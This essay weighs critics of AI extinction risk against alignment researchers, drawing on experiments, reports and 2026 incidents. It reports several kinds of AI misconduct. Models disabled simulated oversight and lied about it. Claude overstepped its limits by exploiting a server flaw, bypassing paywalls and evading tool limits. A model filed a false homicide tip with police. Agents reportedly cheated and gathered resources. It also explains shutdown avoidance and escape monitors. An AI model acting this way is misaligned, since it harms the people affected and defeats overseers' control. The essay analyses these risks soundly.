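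These results show that a claim that makes a product look good can still be largely true, though they don't confirm everything Anthropic said about Mythos. They also count heavily against Hanna and Bender's comparison of language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", because a toy that gives random answers would not break into a network in twelve out of twelve attempts.

But skill at hacking falls far short of the ability to cause human extinction. The tests measured what these models could do when told to attack, not whether they would pursue aims of their own. When a company warns about a model it has already built, a government laboratory can check the claim within months. Nobody can yet check warnings about superintelligence in this way, so it is more reasonable to suspect the speaker's motives.

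### Does it distract people?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, give the fullest version of the distraction argument. They think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but very unlikely. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, funders have only so much money, and researchers can think about only so many problems at once, so making extinction a global priority would leave less time and money for work on surveillance, disinformation or the effects of AI on jobs. They accept some research on the risk of extinction but object to ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war.

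Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the version of this argument that concerns ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Everyone then rated various risks.

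The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if fear of catastrophe crowded out other worries. The 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

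One exception was in the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi asked 4,800 new participants the same question in the third study and found no significant effect, so the earlier drop may have been due to chance.

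This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It says much less about Richards and colleagues' argument, which concerns legislators, funders and researchers. A grant committee with one grant to give has to choose between concerns, while a voter can hold both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. Settling that question would require tracking budgets and legislative agendas over time and estimating what they would have been without the warnings.

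### Who gains from regulation?

Rules written with a future superintelligence in mind could suit today's largest companies. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing AI models openly. Such limits make sense if the fear is an autonomous system beyond human control, but they could also make it harder to prevent monopolies or to see how AI systems work. The licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate could also favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety tests that small rivals can't. Hanna and Bender criticize the "toothless voluntary commitments" that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023.

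People in the industry disagree about existential risk, though. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay calling it an illusion, is a vice president at Google. Anyone who dismisses Altman's warning because of his job would have to dismiss Agüera y Arcas's reassurance for the same reason.

People who campaign on AI safety also don't reliably want what the companies want. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, its account of the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States, treated the industry's campaign groups and pro-safety groups as rivals. It judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, which made strong AI legislation much more likely. If fear of AI simply helped the industry get the laws it wanted, the industry would have had little need to spend money opposing the people who spread that fear.

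The critics have a stronger case against a proposal that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made later that month. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This would be a real constraint if it held, but the companies would negotiate the limits among themselves, and OpenAI's own chief scientist suggested the measure, which is how well a model predicts text.

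## Where this view and alignment researchers disagree

Limits like the ones Altman and Brockman proposed make sense only if a very capable system could escape human control. The people who argue hardest that this could happen do not run AI companies, and they want the companies to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the strongest version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also helped write a shorter version, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, treats the same danger more cautiously.

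### How people could lose control

The argument starts from the premise that AI systems may come to outperform people at pursuing goals. Bensinger and colleagues point out that once a task is automated, computers usually become far better at it than people. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They expect general ability to follow a similar course, ending in a superintelligence that far exceeds people at everything, including science and war. They also expect such a system to pursue goals, because companies want AI that can finish long jobs unsupervised, and that requires it to keep working towards a result when something gets in the way.

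The next step in the argument is that training doesn't reliably determine which goals a system ends up with. Sometimes the measure that developers reward is a poor stand-in for what they want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the measure is a good one. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody could have told during training which goal the agent had learned, because reaching the coin and reaching that spot both earned the full reward.

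A wrong goal is dangerous because control and resources help with almost any goal. A system built to prove theorems will prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switches it off. Avoiding shutdown is therefore useful to it even if it doesn't hate people or value its own survival. If such a system is also better than people at reaching its goals, people could permanently lose control of it.

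Bensinger and colleagues conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Bengio and colleagues stop well short of that conclusion. They say a loss of control requires a system that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allows this. In February 2026, they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind and reported that experts disagree widely about future ones.

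Differences of opinion at each step compound. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 66% overall (0.9⁴), while someone who gives each step 50% arrives at about 6%. Even one person's estimates can vary widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as suggesting a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and also as putting the existential threat at more than 50%.

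Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis rejects the whole chain in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He addresses its older form, in which a machine redesigns itself and each version builds a better one, leading to an intelligence explosion. He finds no case of this in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed it. He writes that human researchers devised every major new architecture of 2023 to 2025, and that performance rose smoothly with computing power instead of suddenly taking off. He adds that annual research spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

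The MMLU figures don't show much, because scores can't exceed 100% and a model already near the top can't gain another 16 points however good it becomes. The argument also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. If people keep improving AI by ordinary engineering, it can surpass human ability gradually.

El Louadi argues more convincingly that a long absence of warning signs should lower people's estimates of the risk. But an irreversible catastrophe can happen at most once, so the relevant warning signs are smaller failures. He says, without citing a source, that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude. Bengio and colleagues did find early signs in laboratories, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But such instructions make misbehaviour more likely, and the models usually failed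 in basic ways or got caught.

### Behaviour without a mind

Readers have to infer Dhaliwal and his co-authors' side of this disagreement from what they write about neural networks. They mainly criticize the supposed likeness between brains and machines, but no step of the alignment argument depends on that likeness. For example, the agent that went to the wrong spot was a simple game-playing program that nobody would take for a mind.

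Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities that worry them purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and make no assumption about consciousness. They define deception, for example, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Public debate is broader. In his essay on "AI doom", *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker discusses consciousness and altruism as well as intelligence.

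If anything, the differences between networks and brains make the worry slightly worse. People are fairly good at guessing what other people want, but their guesses are less reliable for systems that are less like people.

The book challenges the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine can have more or less of. Dhaliwal and colleagues write that people took one understanding of intelligence and projected it onto the brain. In her chapter, Suchman goes further and describes an alternative in which intelligence consists of what people do together in particular places, rather than functions inside a head.

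This makes it difficult to talk about "human-level" AI. Go has a clear scale because every match has a winner, but it is much harder to say what beating people at politics or friendship would mean. The AI systems of early 2026 didn't fit a single scale either. Bengio and colleagues call their abilities "jagged" because leading models reached gold-medal standard on Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

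Still, the alignment argument does not depend on a single scale of intelligence. Bengio and colleagues list particular abilities that would matter for a loss of control, such as planning, persuasion, evading monitoring and self-replication. A system could excel at these even if it were hopeless at friendship. Such uneven ability makes the danger harder to predict. A system could become dangerous before anyone would call it generally intelligent, or it could fail at one routine step, such as the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which models could not reliably pass.

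Bengio and colleagues don't share Suchman's theory of intelligence, but they too would refuse to judge a model in isolation. They think the risk depends heavily on where people put a system: how important the equipment around it is, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A model that answers customers' questions has far fewer opportunities to cause harm than the same model with access to a cloud provider's servers.

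### Closed worlds after 2022

Suchman also objected that neural networks succeed only in closed worlds, where somebody has fixed the inputs and the measure of success. She relied on criticisms that Gary Marcus published in 2018 and 2022. In 2018 he invented the word "schmister" for a sister over ten but under twenty-one. People can use the word as soon as they hear the definition, but he thought neural networks needed huge numbers of examples because they could not grasp abstract relationships like this. In 2022 he pointed out that a program without a neural network had won a contest at the video game NetHack the year before.

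Both examples are outdated. Today's chatbots routinely use words that someone has just made up, and they have improved quickly at unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, in results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

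AI has advanced even further in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This combination of a neural network and a rule-following checker arguably resembles the hybrid systems that Marcus wanted and Suchman expected little from.

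These results refute the idea that networks can't handle anything new. They are weaker evidence against Suchman's view, because a game with a score and a proof with a checker are both closed worlds. She also never quite shared Marcus's complaint. When she read about schmisters, she thought of her own "very lively and embodied sisters", and objected that Marcus had already reduced knowing something to sorting cases into the right categories.

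Forecasting is a better test of her objection because the answers depend on events that haven't happened yet. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In a separate comparison from May to August, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. People still write the questions and set the scoring rules, so the task is only partly open.

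Robots have to deal with physical things, with mixed results. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and factories are among the most orderly physical environments. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

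Accidents provide the most direct evidence against confinement. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, and it briefed the White House. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

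More serious incidents came earlier in the year. The UK's AI Security Institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models also broke into real systems in other tests, where a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

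So these systems can act outside the worlds their makers close off for them. But one of the October cases also supports Suchman. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a police department a tip about a homicide that included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model had seen nobody. It could fill in the form, but it did not act on the difference between a practice exercise and a murder inquiry, where a false lead can waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion. Suchman would say the model lacked knowledge that people gain by living among others. An alignment researcher would say the system did something its makers didn't want. Both descriptions fit, and lacking that knowledge did not keep the model harmless.

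The incidents support some steps of the alignment argument more than others. Training hadn't made the models respect every limit their developers intended. Taking paywalled data to finish a job is also a small example of how extra access helps a model achieve a goal. But a model needs no goals of its own to do any of this, since each of the October workarounds could have been a way to finish an assigned task, and cheating at a task falls far short of trying to take power.

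Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) draw a darker conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, which looks back on the summer from September. They describe swarms of agents at OpenAI coordinating "to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and internet access", claims that investigators can check against logs. They also write of agents investigating their own mortality and sacrificing themselves for others, and repeat a podcaster's description of the swarms as secret "civilizations". Dhaliwal and his co-authors on *Neural Networks* would have good reason to object to that language, because it credits software with an inner life that the argument doesn't need: the cheating and hacking would be just as serious without it.

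### Who defines the problem

Critics and alignment researchers would study different things even if they agreed about everything machines can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which shows the technical field's agenda, has chapters on testing systems, specifying a system's purpose, building it, and verifying that it works as specified. It focuses on the model, though a section on risk assessment covers effects on society. Critical AI studies usually starts with the people and institutions around the model, and studies who does the work, who owns the computers and who profits.

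Bengio and colleagues give critics some grounds for complaint. They narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI ability, and so dropped the 2025 edition's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They left those subjects to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. They kept a chapter on labour, which reports that four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

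The deeper dispute is over whose intentions a system should follow. Suchman notes that people decide what counts as a correct output, and that programmers write the objective a network is trained to meet. Bengio and colleagues leave the question open, calling a system misaligned if it conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". Those groups often want different things. A system that helps an employer spy on its staff is aligned with the employer but harms the staff, so making AI obey its owners wouldn't help them. But a company with fair contracts, unionised staff and a small carbon footprint could still train a system it can't control.

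El Louadi separates observable risks, such as job losses and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence, and wants governments to act on the observable ones. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because his own figure for job losses, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, although other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Harm to workers deserves attention before anyone can measure it precisely, and the same reasoning applies to a loss of control.

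Suchman proposes that engineers adopt the computer scientist Philip Agre's idea of a "critical technical practice", in which researchers question their own concepts and methods as part of the job. Alignment researchers already do a version of this when they ask whether a test measures what they think it does. They less often ask whether a company should be building the system at all, though this is the main question for Yudkowsky and Soares.

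Both sides have reasons to distrust companies that investigate themselves. El Louadi fears that the largest firms will present themselves as the only credible judges of safety and so escape other regulation. Yudkowsky and colleagues complain that OpenAI was slow to admit what its agents had done. They say people learned only in August, partly from an investigation by the testing group METR, that matters were much worse than the first announcements implied. Anthropic has accepted some outside scrutiny, publishing its account of the British incident alongside an independent report. But it runs its new safeguards itself, such as the classifier described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which blocks a model's attempts to escape a testing environment and alerts a human. Anthropic itself also judged the effects of the October cases to be minimal. Police in Philadelphia, who had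 received the false murder tip, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

An alignment researcher would probably want inspectors to examine the model, its training and the logs of what it did. A scholar in Suchman's tradition would probably also want them to examine the contracts, the labour conditions and the reasons for deploying the system. The false tip called for both kinds of inspection, since inspectors could learn from the logs how the model came to send it, but not why the company was running evaluations on live public websites.
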